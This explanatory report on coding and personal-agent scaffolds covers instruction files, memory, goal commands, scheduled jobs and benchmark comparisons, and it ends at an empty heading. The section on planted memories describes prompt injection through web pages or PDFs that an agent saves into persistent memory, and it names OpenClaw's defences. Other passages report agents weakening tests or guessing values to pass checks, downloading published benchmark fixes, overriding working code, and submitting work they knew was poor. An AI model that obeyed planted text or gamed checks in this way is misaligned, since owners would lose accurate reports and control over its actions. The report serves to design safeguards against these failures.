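Programmers have the most experience with memory that people write for their agents. In October 2026, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found AGENTS.md or its Claude Code equivalent, CLAUDE.md, in 26.3% of 22,854 popular and active projects. Controlled tests have found that these files have little effect on whether the resulting code works.

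Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four combinations of agent and model. On 138 tasks from projects that had an instruction file such as AGENTS.md, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, while model-generated files lowered it by 2%. Either difference could easily be due to chance. Costs rose by more than 20% on average because the agents followed the instructions and did more exploring and testing. General descriptions of the project didn't help.

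*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found that Claude Code passed 55.6% of its runs with a context file and 53.3% without one, while Codex passed 56.9% with a file and 58.8% without. The study used at most 17 tasks per agent, so it would often have missed even a large effect. Khatri also examined runs that had nearly passed and found programming mistakes that no information in the file would have prevented. One file included a warning that the project's full test suite took more than 20 minutes, and with that file Claude Code ran the suite less often and finished in about a quarter less time. According to Khatri's summary, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) also found that Codex ran for less time and produced fewer output tokens when it had a context file.

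These results fit with Mishra and Mishra's finding that memory could raise success from zero to nearly 100%. A coding agent can learn most of what it needs from the code, so an instruction file adds little, but a personal agent can't learn that its owner hates early appointments by reading a calendar. An instruction file is most useful for facts that the agent can't discover, or can discover only with great effort.

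An agent can still break a written rule. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites a system called ContextCov that turns the rules in AGENTS.md into automatic checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% with the same rules only in the prompt.

### Outdated and planted memories

An instruction file can also be outdated. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the file asked for one convention and the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

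Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two sources reach the model. The scaffold presents the file as instructions and the code as tool output, which developers train models to give less authority. When they added a sentence to the user's own instruction file to give existing code precedence over documentation, the agents followed the code in 91.4% of their choices.

The same could happen with errands, for instance if MEMORY.md has the dentist's old address and the booking page shows the new one. An owner could add a similar sentence that gives current websites precedence over stored facts. That sentence should apply only to facts. Models give tool output less authority because an attacker can plant instructions in a web page, and a broad exception would weaken that protection.

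Memory makes such an attack more serious because one successful instruction can return in every later session. OpenClaw's example is a web page that tells the agent to save an important note to always run a program from that site. To keep such text out of MEMORY.md, OpenClaw records each memory's origin in a database field that the model can't write to. After a tool returns web content, OpenClaw treats everything the agent writes as untrusted until the user's next message. Dreaming can't promote untrusted notes, and OpenClaw never inserts them automatically. A search can still return them, with a warning.

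The protection works only if each tool labels its results as coming from the network. Reading a local file doesn't trigger it, so an instruction in a PDF that the owner downloaded could enter the notes as the agent's own observation. OpenClaw says its checks don't stop every attack of this kind.

### Would a larger context window be enough?

If the whole history fits in the prompt, the agent doesn't have to predict which details will matter later. Giving the model the full history was among the most reliable methods in Mishra and Mishra's tests of revised facts. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, it scored 66.6% on LongMemEval, compared with 65.6% for the best memory system. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) found that models with the full conversation recalled more facts on most benchmarks than a system that stored extracted facts, because extraction discards part of what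 the user said.

The main reply is that histories keep growing. An agent that reads and writes 100,000 tokens of new text a day would fill a million-token window in ten days and accumulate 36.5 million tokens in a year. Sending a long history with every call also costs more. *Beyond the Context Window* estimates that the memory system becomes cheaper after about ten interactions. In Mishra and Mishra's customer-support tests, sending the full history cost nearly twice as much per session as using the fact store, although the difference was less than a tenth of a cent because the histories were short.

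More text doesn't always improve the answers either. On customer-support tasks that required several remembered facts, Mishra and Mishra's agent succeeded 60% of the time with the full history and 80% with the fact store. *RPMem* (2026) tested a memory that keeps information in numerical parameters instead of text. Across five models, this memory scored 6 to 20 percentage points higher than the better of two alternatives, the full history and no history.

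For a project that lasts a few days, a large context window may well be the better choice. Over months, a person or a program still has to select what goes into it. The complete history would also contain every planted instruction the agent had ever read, and the conversation about the friend's illness that the owner wanted to delete.

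## How is an agent given goals, and how does it know when to stop?

A request such as "move my dentist appointment" ends once the agent has dealt with it. Owners also give agents longer-lasting instructions. A standing rule, such as "never send mail without asking", applies to everything the agent does. The scaffold stores a standing goal, such as "get the tests passing", and keeps presenting it to the agent until the agent meets it or the owner withdraws it.

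| Instruction | Where the scaffold keeps it | When the model receives it again |
|---|---|---|
| Request | In the conversation | With every call, until compaction or the end of the session |
| Standing rule | In an instruction file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | In every session |
| Standing goal | In the saved state of one session | In later turns of that session, while the goal is active |

A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and handing back control.

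"Keep the tests passing" is a goal with no end. If it were set with the goal commands described below, an agent could meet it the first time the tests passed, and the scaffold would then stop pursuing it. A permanent duty needs a standing rule and a schedule that wakes the agent to check. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* recommends this combination and warns that without a trigger such orders "become suggestions".

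### Standing rules

According to Anthropic, Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md when a session starts, not before each turn. If a user adds "never send mail without asking" to the file during a session, that session won't have the rule until its next compaction, unless the user opens the file with the "/memory" command. Typing the rule into the chat as well gives the agent the rule in the meantime. Compaction may drop the typed version, but Claude Code then restores the main CLAUDE.md, according to Plannotator's documentation.

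Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* recommends keeping each instruction file under 200 lines, because Claude follows longer files less reliably. It also warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between two conflicting rules. An owner who wants to block outgoing mail whatever the model decides needs a hook, which is a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a fixed point. This hook would run before each tool call.

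Standing rules can also give permission. OpenClaw's standing orders go in AGENTS.md and set out what the agent may do, what triggers it, which actions need approval and when it should ask for help. In OpenClaw's example for household or business finances, the agent analyses new transactions without asking first. It alerts the owner at once to any item over $500, asks about transactions it can't identify, and reports a failure after two retries instead of guessing.

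### Goal commands

Claude Code gained its "/goal" command in a version released on 11 May 2026, according to Inventive HQ. OpenAI made a similar mode generally available in Codex on 21 May, gihyo.jp (2026) reported. OpenClaw also has one.

Take the folder of 60 contracts again. The owner types "/goal" followed by "deadlines.csv has a row for each of the 60 files, with renewal date and notice period, or stop after 20 turns". Anthropic describes what happens next:

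1. Claude Code stores the condition and starts a turn with it as the instruction.
2. The agent works until it would normally stop. Suppose it has listed 41 contracts and writes a progress report.
3. Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation to a small, fast model, the evaluator.
4. The evaluator returns one of three verdicts with a short reason: met, not yet met, or impossible.
5. After "not yet met", Claude Code starts another turn and passes on the reason, such as "19 files are missing". After either of the other verdicts, it clears the goal.

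The command doesn't change the agent's permissions, so a session in manual mode still waits for approval whenever a tool call requires it.

Codex and OpenClaw let the model that did the work decide whether the goal is complete. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* says the prompts for each new turn require the model to compare the objective with files, test results or other evidence before it marks the goal complete. OpenClaw's *Goal* explains that each turn includes a line with the objective, and that the scaffold queues a hidden message to continue whenever a turn ends normally with the goal still active.

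| | Claude Code | Codex | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the goal is met | A separate model | The working model | The working model, or the owner |
| What happens without progress | The loop stops after several turns without a tool call | One automatic turn without a tool call suppresses the next | The agent can mark the goal blocked after the same obstacle in three consecutive turns |
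| Spending limit | A clause in the condition | A budget | An optional token budget |

Each approach has a weakness. Claude Code's evaluator didn't do the work it judges, but it can't open files or run commands. If the agent says it has listed all 60 contracts in a spreadsheet, the evaluator has only that statement as evidence, unless the condition requires the agent to count the rows and show the result. A Codex or OpenClaw agent can open the spreadsheet, but it is judging its own work.

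OpenClaw's agent can't pause, clear or replace an unfinished goal, so it can't quietly switch to an easier one. OpenClaw adds a reminder of the goal to each turn, but shortens it if the goal is long. If an owner puts "cancel nothing" at the end of a long goal, the reminder may leave it out, although the agent can still look up the full text with a tool.

### Plans outside the context, and fresh starts

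A single objective gives the agent little help in dividing up a long job, so developers keep a specification or task list outside the context window, where compaction can't shorten it. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) describes an open-source system called Intent that takes this approach, which the entrepreneur Clement Pang presented at an event in November 2026. Agents can read, search and edit the specification as they work. Intent also records which tasks block others. When finishing one task makes new ones possible, Intent adds a hint to the agent's context, because models often treat a job as finished and stop too early.

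Intent can also replace an agent whose context is filling up. A new agent starts, the two exchange information, and the old one ends. This avoids compaction, but the new agent still depends on which information the old one passes on.

A restart loop starts a new agent on the same prompt for every attempt. OpenClaw's isolated jobs can work this way because each run has a fresh context. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a private note, called scratch, that a job can read and update from one run to the next. In the contracts example, the note could list the finished files. Without it, every new agent would have to work out where the last one stopped, and might repeat a method that had already failed.

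Even an agent that keeps its context can repeat itself. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* (2026), a researcher describes an OpenClaw agent that kept repeating itself while debugging a script. After the owner suggested that it take notes on what it had already tried, the agent mostly stopped repeating itself.

### Scheduled jobs

A goal command starts the next turn when the previous one ends. That is wasteful when the agent is waiting for something, such as a free slot at the dentist. A scheduled job runs a prompt at set times instead.

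Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* describes a "/loop" command that runs a prompt repeatedly. The user can set a fixed interval or let Claude choose a delay of between one minute and one hour after each run. If Claude chooses the delay, it can also end the loop when the task is complete. The loop runs only while Claude Code is open. Anthropic's cloud version runs even when the computer is off, at most once an hour, and never stops to ask for permission.

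A job can continue the existing conversation or start a new one. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* recommends the existing conversation for monitoring something during current work, because the agent already has the background. A new session costs less per run, but the job's prompt has to contain everything the agent needs.

An owner can forget granting a permission that is still in force. According to the notes in *OpenClaw Standing Orders*, OpenClaw limits a job's connected tools to the authority they had when the owner created or reauthorised the job. It also lists the standing approvals of recurring jobs so that the owner can revoke them.

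### What a heartbeat costs

OpenClaw became known for its heartbeat, which regularly woke the agent to check whether anything needed attention, even if its owner hadn't sent a message. Originally, the agent checked a list in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. If it had nothing to report, it replied "HEARTBEAT_OK", and the scaffold discarded that reply. OpenClaw has since replaced the heartbeat with an ordinary scheduled job called "Proactive check". By default, the job still runs every 30 minutes in the agent's main conversation, once the agent is idle.

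An agent that wakes every 30 minutes makes 48 calls a day. If each call has 20,000 tokens of context, the agent uses 960,000 input tokens a day before it does any task. According to OpenClaw's documentation for the old heartbeat, a run uses about 100,000 tokens with the full conversation history and 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session.

| Arrangement | Calls a day | Input tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
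| 20,000 tokens, day and night | 48 | 960,000 |
| 20,000 tokens, 8 a.m. to 10 p.m. only | 28 | 560,000 |
| Full history of 100,000 tokens | 48 | 4.8 million |
| Fresh session of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens | 48 | 96,000 to 240,000 |

At $3 per million input tokens, for example, the first arrangement would cost $2.88 a day and the full history $14.40. Prompt caching could lower the bill if the provider still has the earlier work stored after half an hour. Tool use raises the bill, since an agent that opens the inbox before replying makes at least two calls per check. The Hugging Face article mentions people who lost $20 overnight to a misconfigured heartbeat, but gives no details.

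OpenClaw skips the check without calling the model if its checklist is explicitly empty. If the owner never created a checklist, the check still runs. An owner who doesn't want the check can delete its job, and OpenClaw won't recreate it.

Running the agent only when something has happened costs less than having it check repeatedly. A short script can check the dentist's booking page every few minutes without using any tokens and call the agent when a slot appears. At the same event in November, David Cramer, a co-founder of the software company Sentry, recommended such triggers over repeated checks. Wroblewski's notes on Cramer's talk include a second-hand report that the software company Intercom found about 60% of its token spending went on checking pull requests. Cramer also found that asking an agent to return a "no reply" marker doesn't reliably stop it from replying, and that a tool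 call to end the turn works much better.

### Vague and checkable goals

OpenAI contrasts "Improve performance" with the goal of getting a shop's checkout delay below 120 milliseconds for 95% of requests on a named benchmark, while the correctness tests still pass. If the delay falls from 180 to 135 milliseconds, an agent with the vague goal could reasonably stop, but one with the specific goal has to continue.

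The same method works for errands. "Sort out my subscriptions" could mean a list, a budget or a dozen cancellations. OpenAI recommends that a goal define six things, which for this task might be:

| Part of the goal | Checkable version |
|---|---|
| Outcome | A spreadsheet row for every recurring charge on this year's bank statements |
| Evidence | A quotation from the contract or email that states the price and notice period |
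| Constraints | Cancel nothing and contact nobody |
| Boundaries | Use only the statements, the contracts folder and the mailbox |
| Choosing the next step | Look for the document behind the largest unexplained charge |
| When to give up | After two failed searches for a charge, list it as unexplained and name the missing document |

A goal can also be too narrow. OpenAI's example is "Fix the failing checkout test", which may lead the agent to look in the wrong place if the fault is in another piece of software. The agent needs a fixed standard for the result and some freedom in how to reach it. For tasks without such a standard, like choosing a present, OpenAI advises using an ordinary prompt instead, which lets the owner judge each suggestion.

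### Stopping too early

Unless the owner sets another rule, an agent stops when it judges the task finished. This is usually enough for the dentist appointment, because the owner reads the answer straight away and can object. Pang's observation that models often stop early matters more in longer jobs. OpenClaw says agents most often fail by acknowledging a task without completing it, and Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) gives early stopping as a reason to use "/goal". Pang, OpenClaw and Anthropic all build agent software and have seen many runs, but none gives a failure rate.

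A stricter rule is to require the agent's work to pass a test before it can stop. In Claude Code, a "Stop hook" can run a script each time the agent tries to finish, and send it back to work if the spreadsheet has fewer than 60 rows. The script applies the same standard every time and doesn't need a model. But it can't check whether a renewal date is correct unless someone has already written down the correct dates.

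### Meeting the test but not its purpose

An agent that has to fill 60 rows could guess the dates it can't find. A coding agent could make a failing test pass by weakening the test. To prevent this, Anthropic suggests adding constraints to the goal, such as "no other test file is modified". Even with that constraint, the agent could still write code that handles only the cases in the test.

Written rules can cause a similar failure, as when Codex followed outdated instruction files in Xu and Wu's experiment and broke working code.

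Allowing an honest partial result in the goal can reduce the temptation. OpenAI describes asking Codex to reproduce a finance paper called *Deep Hedging*. The goal required a report that separated exact reproductions from approximate ones and from results Codex couldn't reproduce. Codex rebuilt much of the work but reported that it couldn't reproduce the paper exactly, because the paper didn't include the original random seeds or trained models. OpenAI shows only this one run, so we don't know what Codex would have reported if the goal had been only "Reproduce the paper".

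### Continuing for too long

Limits on time or money catch failures that other stopping rules miss. Microsoft describes an agent that gets a weak result from a tool and keeps retrying until it has made a few hundred calls and spent more than the task was worth. No single call looks wrong, so Microsoft recommends tracking and limiting the cost of each run.

Some of these limits are weaker than they look. In Claude Code, a turn limit such as "stop after 20 turns" is part of the goal's condition, so the agent reports the count and the evaluator judges it from the conversation. Resuming a saved session resets the scaffold's own count. OpenClaw says its token budget does not cap the bill, and resuming a goal that has reached its budget starts a new budget. The owner can't set the budget in the "/goal" command and has to ask the agent to set it. Prepaid credit is a firmer limit because Claude Code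 clears the goal when the balance runs out.

An agent may also keep pursuing a goal its owner no longer needs. Suppose it is looking for a morning dentist appointment, and the dentist's office phones the owner and books one. The call doesn't appear in the agent's context, so the agent may keep looking. Claude Code's evaluator can judge a goal met, unmet or impossible, and OpenClaw's agent can mark it complete or blocked, but neither has an option for a goal that is no longer wanted. The owner has to remember to clear it. Both scaffolds allow one goal per session, so an owner with several sessions may have several goals to remember, and some may conflict.

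Anthropic has added limits to Claude Code for forgotten work. A repeating job in a session runs one last time after seven days and then deletes itself. Claude Code can also wake an idle session to check on background work for a goal. Since version 2.1.246, it stops after three check-ins without a new message from the user. Earlier versions had no such limit.

The owner can also add an exit condition to the goal, such as "or stop if the calendar already shows a morning appointment". The agent then has to check the calendar as it works, because the evaluator has access only to what appears in the conversation.

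## How much does the scaffold change what the same model can do?

To measure what a scaffold contributes, researchers give one model the same tasks in different scaffolds and compare the results. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks in one scaffold and 50 in another, and nothing else has changed, the ten-point gap comes from either the scaffold or chance.

A poor or badly matched scaffold can ruin a good model's work, but competent scaffolds mostly reach similar success rates, sometimes at very different costs. This helps explain why experiments of this kind in 2026 had such different results. In some, a different scaffold doubled a model's success rate or cut its costs a hundredfold. In others, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI did no better than simple scaffolds.

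### Tasks and chance

Three measures come up often in this research:

- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software issues from 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The agent has to write a fix that passes the project's tests.
- GAIA has 466 questions for a general assistant, at three levels of difficulty. Answering them takes several steps, such as searching the web and reading files.
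- A model's time horizon is the length of task it can be expected to complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes these estimates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

A model's output varies between runs, so an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. To measure how much this matters, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, in the open-source coding agent OpenCode, and in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model only a command line. They then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed.

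On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks. Switching the scaffold also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. Most of these changes cancel out, because some tasks go from failure to success and others from success to failure.

A single run can still mislead. On 445 easier tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 percentage points of each other in the first run. In the second, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, which would have been statistically significant on its own. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant. Liu and Han calculate that 45 tasks would reveal a true 13-point difference only about half the time, and that 445 tasks would reveal a 5-point difference four times in five. Most of the other experiments used far fewer than 445 tasks.

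### Evidence for large effects

The largest differences come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of models in different scaffolds. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the leaderboard's data on 18 models. For many benchmarks, the data include both a specialist scaffold for that kind of task and a generalist scaffold.

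In one of the benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent has to reproduce the results of research papers. On this benchmark, changing the scaffold could give the same accuracy for as little as a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving equals roughly two years of algorithmic progress.

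They also tested whether scaffolds or models explained more of the variation in accuracy. They predicted accuracy from the benchmark and the cost of the run, then added either the scaffold or the model. Adding the scaffold improved the predictions more, but this method favours scaffolds. Expensive models tend to be more capable, so accounting for cost first removes part of the difference between models. Most scaffolds also ran on only one benchmark, so the calculation could fit each scaffold to its benchmark, while each model got a single adjustment for all benchmarks. The result is about accuracy at a given cost, and doesn't show that the scaffold matters more than the model when cost is ignored.

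Accuracy also varied a lot between scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites leaderboard results from a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-agent, a scaffold for repairing software, and 34% in the generalist scaffold. GPT-5 solved 46% in SWE-agent and 12% in the generalist scaffold.

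Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs of each combination. Their minimal scaffold didn't compress the context or retry after a failed tool call. The improved scaffold did both. The full scaffold also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
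| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points. Changing the model within one scaffold moved the score by only 2.5 to 5 points, but the three models had been chosen for the comparison with similar scores on a coding leaderboard. If a weaker model had been included, changing the model could have mattered more than changing the scaffold.

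In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA's two easier levels, after preregistering the hypotheses and methods. The first scaffold was the plain ReAct loop. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. The third had the model write a full plan before using any tools.

The largest gap was 28 points, on Level 2, where Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These figures leave out runs that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's web-fetching service. Starace's primary analysis counts those runs as wrong answers, which halves the gap to 14 points. The true effect may lie between the two figures, because the fault hurt the two structured scaffolds for reasons unrelated to their design, but leaving out the affected runs may have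 removed some of the harder questions. In the primary analysis, the gaps for the other four models on Level 2 ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.5 to 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to a personal agent's work, such as cleaning up sales data or collecting documents from a group of people. The researchers ran ten models in seven scaffolds, including OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex, on 274 general tasks. A program checked the finished files and gave credit for each correct part. For nine of the models, the average score out of 100 was 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in the best scaffold than in the worst. For Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough that the researchers ran it themselves, the difference was 39.2 points.

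One weak scaffold, Nanobot, accounts for much of the usual gap between scaffolds. Nanobot, a lightweight personal agent, came last with six of the ten models. Without it, the range of GPT-5.6 Sol's scores across scaffolds shrinks from 6.6 points to 3.3.

The share of tasks that agents fully completed varied more between scaffolds than the average score did. GLM-5.3 fully completed 22% of tasks in Codex and 36% in OpenCode. No scaffold was best for every model, so Yao and colleagues also tested choosing one for each model, using some tasks to make the choice and others to measure the result. This raised the share of fully completed tasks by about 2.6 percentage points compared with using the same scaffold for every model, but barely changed the average score.

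### Evidence for small effects

METR normally measures time horizons with two general scaffolds, a ReAct loop and Triframe. In Triframe, several sub-agents propose actions and others rate them, then the scaffold carries out the highest-rated one. Many people expected Claude Code and Codex to do much better, given how much work their makers had put into them.

In February 2026, METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, both running Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe, both running GPT-5. To estimate the role of chance, METR recalculated each comparison many times on random samples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, in case it had been running out, but the result barely changed.

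These figures don't rule out a modest advantage. METR's connections to the two products were still rough, and its researcher thought small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, could moderately improve their results.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Depending on the scaffold, Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% to 50% of the tasks and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% to 46%. Even the 8-point gap for MiniMax could be due to chance. But the scaffolds failed in different ways. OpenHands-SDK accepted plausible but wrong solutions in 14 of its 100 attempts, while the other two never did. A user would have to check its work more carefully, even though its success rate was as good as the others'.

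Liu and Han's experiment included a more recent model, Claude Opus 5.5. On the 45 hardest tasks, it solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the easier tasks, Claude Code led by about 2 points, which could also be due to chance. Liu and Han made twelve comparisons between two scaffolds on those easier tasks, using results from four models. In eight, they ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction, with 90% confidence.

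SWE-bench Verified could make scaffolds look more alike than they are. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have seen its tasks or solutions during training. Epoch AI also labels it "flawed". A model that remembers a fix can write it in almost any scaffold, and an agent with web access may not need to remember it. In 71% of Liu and Han's early runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off internet access.

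*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) avoided most contamination by using 80 tasks from private company code and from programming contests held after the models' training data ended. It compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's own agent software with deepagents, a scaffold that works with models from several companies. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of the tasks in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in deepagents. So contamination probably isn't the main reason other studies found small differences.

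The average for Opus may combine two opposite effects. Anthropic's scaffold was 9 points behind on the company code and almost 24 points ahead on the contest problems. Arjmandi noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, and there were just 19 contest problems, so the pattern needs a new test.

### Weak and mismatched scaffolds

Many of the large gaps are measured against a poor scaffold. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left basic features out of their minimal scaffold. Moving from the improved scaffold to the full one added 9 points for GLM-5.1 but only 1.5 for Kimi K2.6. The leaderboard's generalist scaffold requires the model to write Python code for every action, even a web search, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that many of their results depend on using it as the baseline. Lewis measured a large improvement, but in a small context window and against a configuration that never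 shortened old tool results.

A good scaffold can score poorly because of how researchers connect it to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold, running the same model, scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

Sometimes a model works poorly with a particular scaffold. In *Harness-Bench*, Qwen3.8-27B scored 39 points lower in Goose than in OpenCode, another open-source agent. In Goose, Qwen kept requesting a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have. Other models recovered by reading the files from the command line. These requests explain only part of the gap, since Yao and colleagues found them in just 33 of the 261 runs they inspected. In some tasks, Qwen worked out what to do but kept reconsidering the details and never wrote a plan.

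Liu and Han found a smaller mismatch with the same model. On the 445 easier tasks, Qwen's solve rate was 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. When a single response reached the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode ended the attempt and lost 33 tasks this way. Allowing longer responses seemed to help, although the improvement could have been due to chance.

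With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks, so it is not a bad scaffold in general. Someone choosing a scaffold would therefore learn little from a comparison that used a different model from the one they plan to use.

In Starace's comparison, the ReAct agent had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor instead. The 28-point gap therefore reflects both the tools and the structure. Opus gained about as much from the scaffold with a separate plan as from the one with a rater, which would make sense if the search tool caused much of the improvement.

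Structure mattered in at least one case. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 23% of the easier questions when it had to write its plan first, 23 points below its best result. It did better in the setup with a planner, actor and rater, which had the same tools.

### Scaffolds built for one benchmark

The advantage of specialist scaffolds may not carry over to other work. The CORE-Bench scaffold, for example, has instructions written specifically for reproducing research papers. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that scaffolds like this may be "overfit", or too closely tailored to their own benchmark to do well elsewhere.

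In a worse case, data from an airline customer-service benchmark had leaked into a scaffold designed for that benchmark, which made the scores meaningless. Kapoor and colleagues discovered the leak only by examining the agents' logs, after they had paid for the runs, and they left the scaffold out of their results.

A scaffold specialized for one kind of task doesn't help every model. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, a scaffold that repeatedly corrects its own code made models cheaper to run and more accurate. But on GAIA, a specialist research scaffold improved some models and made others worse.

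Because a personal agent may have to do tasks as different as moving an appointment and comparing insurance policies, the hundredfold saving on CORE-Bench is a poor guide to what its owner would gain by switching scaffolds. The result is more relevant to someone who wants an agent to do one kind of task thousands of times.

### Similar success at different costs

Studies that found little difference in accuracy often found a larger difference in cost. Vats and Golev report the most extreme example, in which OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, with about the same success rate.

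That figure is probably much too high. With Qwen, Goose used 28,142 tokens per solved task. Averaged over all 50 tasks, at about 18 turns each, that is only 750 tokens per turn, although each turn should resend the instructions and the earlier conversation. Goose's count may therefore leave out most of the repeated text. Vats and Golev mention differences in counting as one possible reason for the gap. In *Harness-Bench*, which used other models and tasks, OpenCode averaged 331,000 tokens per task and Goose 249,000, a ratio of only 1.3.

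Arjmandi made a similar mistake and corrected it. Some agent software includes cached text in its count of what the model has read, and some reports it separately. The first version of the study treated both kinds of count the same way and overstated many of the costs for deepagents by a factor of five to eight. In the corrected version, deepagents cost about 20% more per solved task than OpenAI's scaffold. With Opus, it is still unknown which scaffold is cheaper, because 58 runs ended without a record of their token use.

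Liu and Han calculated costs from each run's token counts and the provider's list prices. The table gives the average cost of one attempt at the 45 hardest tasks, taken from the first run of each combination.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.81 yuan | 0.97 yuan | 0.56 yuan |
| HY4-Preview | 2.86 yuan | 4.13 yuan | 2.41 yuan |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.98 yuan | 1.02 yuan | 0.66 yuan |
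| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.42 | $0.39 | $0.39 |

Token use depends partly on how much text the scaffold sends with each call and how many calls it makes. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens, compared with 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, so mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite having the shortest instructions.

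More expensive scaffolds didn't reliably produce better results. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, but the difference in success rates was small enough to be due to chance. In *Harness-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $0.95 per task in Nanobot and $0.32 in OpenClaw, but it completed more tasks in OpenClaw. OpenClaw was the cheapest scaffold overall, at about $0.15 per task.

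### Interactive tools without a user

People usually check on Claude Code and Codex as they work. METR's tasks allow no human input, which may hide some of what these products do well. At the end of many Codex runs, GPT-5 offered to do more work if the user wanted it. In one Claude Code run, Opus recognised only at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway, whereas a user could have told it to try something else.

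The blog post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that Claude Code and Codex, rather than better models, produced much of the improvement that programmers noticed between April and December 2025. It also wrongly claims that METR doesn't test these products. METR first tried Claude Code in April 2025. The argument about 2025 is harder to settle because, as the post mentions, Opus 4.5 came out alongside a major update to Claude Code, so programmers got a better model and a better scaffold at about the same time.

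None of the experiments described here had a person working with the agent, so they can't show how much time an owner saves when a scaffold makes it easy to follow the work, interrupt it or undo a change. Repeating METR's comparison using the newest models would also add little. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its current task set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

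### Which model looks best

A scaffold that suits some models better than others can change their order on a leaderboard. Gundlach and colleagues found that the order stayed much the same on one benchmark of scientific programming but changed substantially on most of the others.

Zhang and colleagues found that changing the scaffold reversed which model scored higher in six of nine pairwise comparisons. The models' scores were so close that these reversals are less dramatic than they sound. Two of them depend on Kimi K2.6's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 in the improved scaffold, a difference of one success in 200 attempts.

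Larger differences between models persist when the scaffold changes. On Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks, Opus 5.5 solved at least 36 in every scaffold and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B never solved more than 15. An owner can trust a gap of that size, but a lead of two or three points in Claude Code is weak evidence of which model will do better in OpenClaw.

### Following rules

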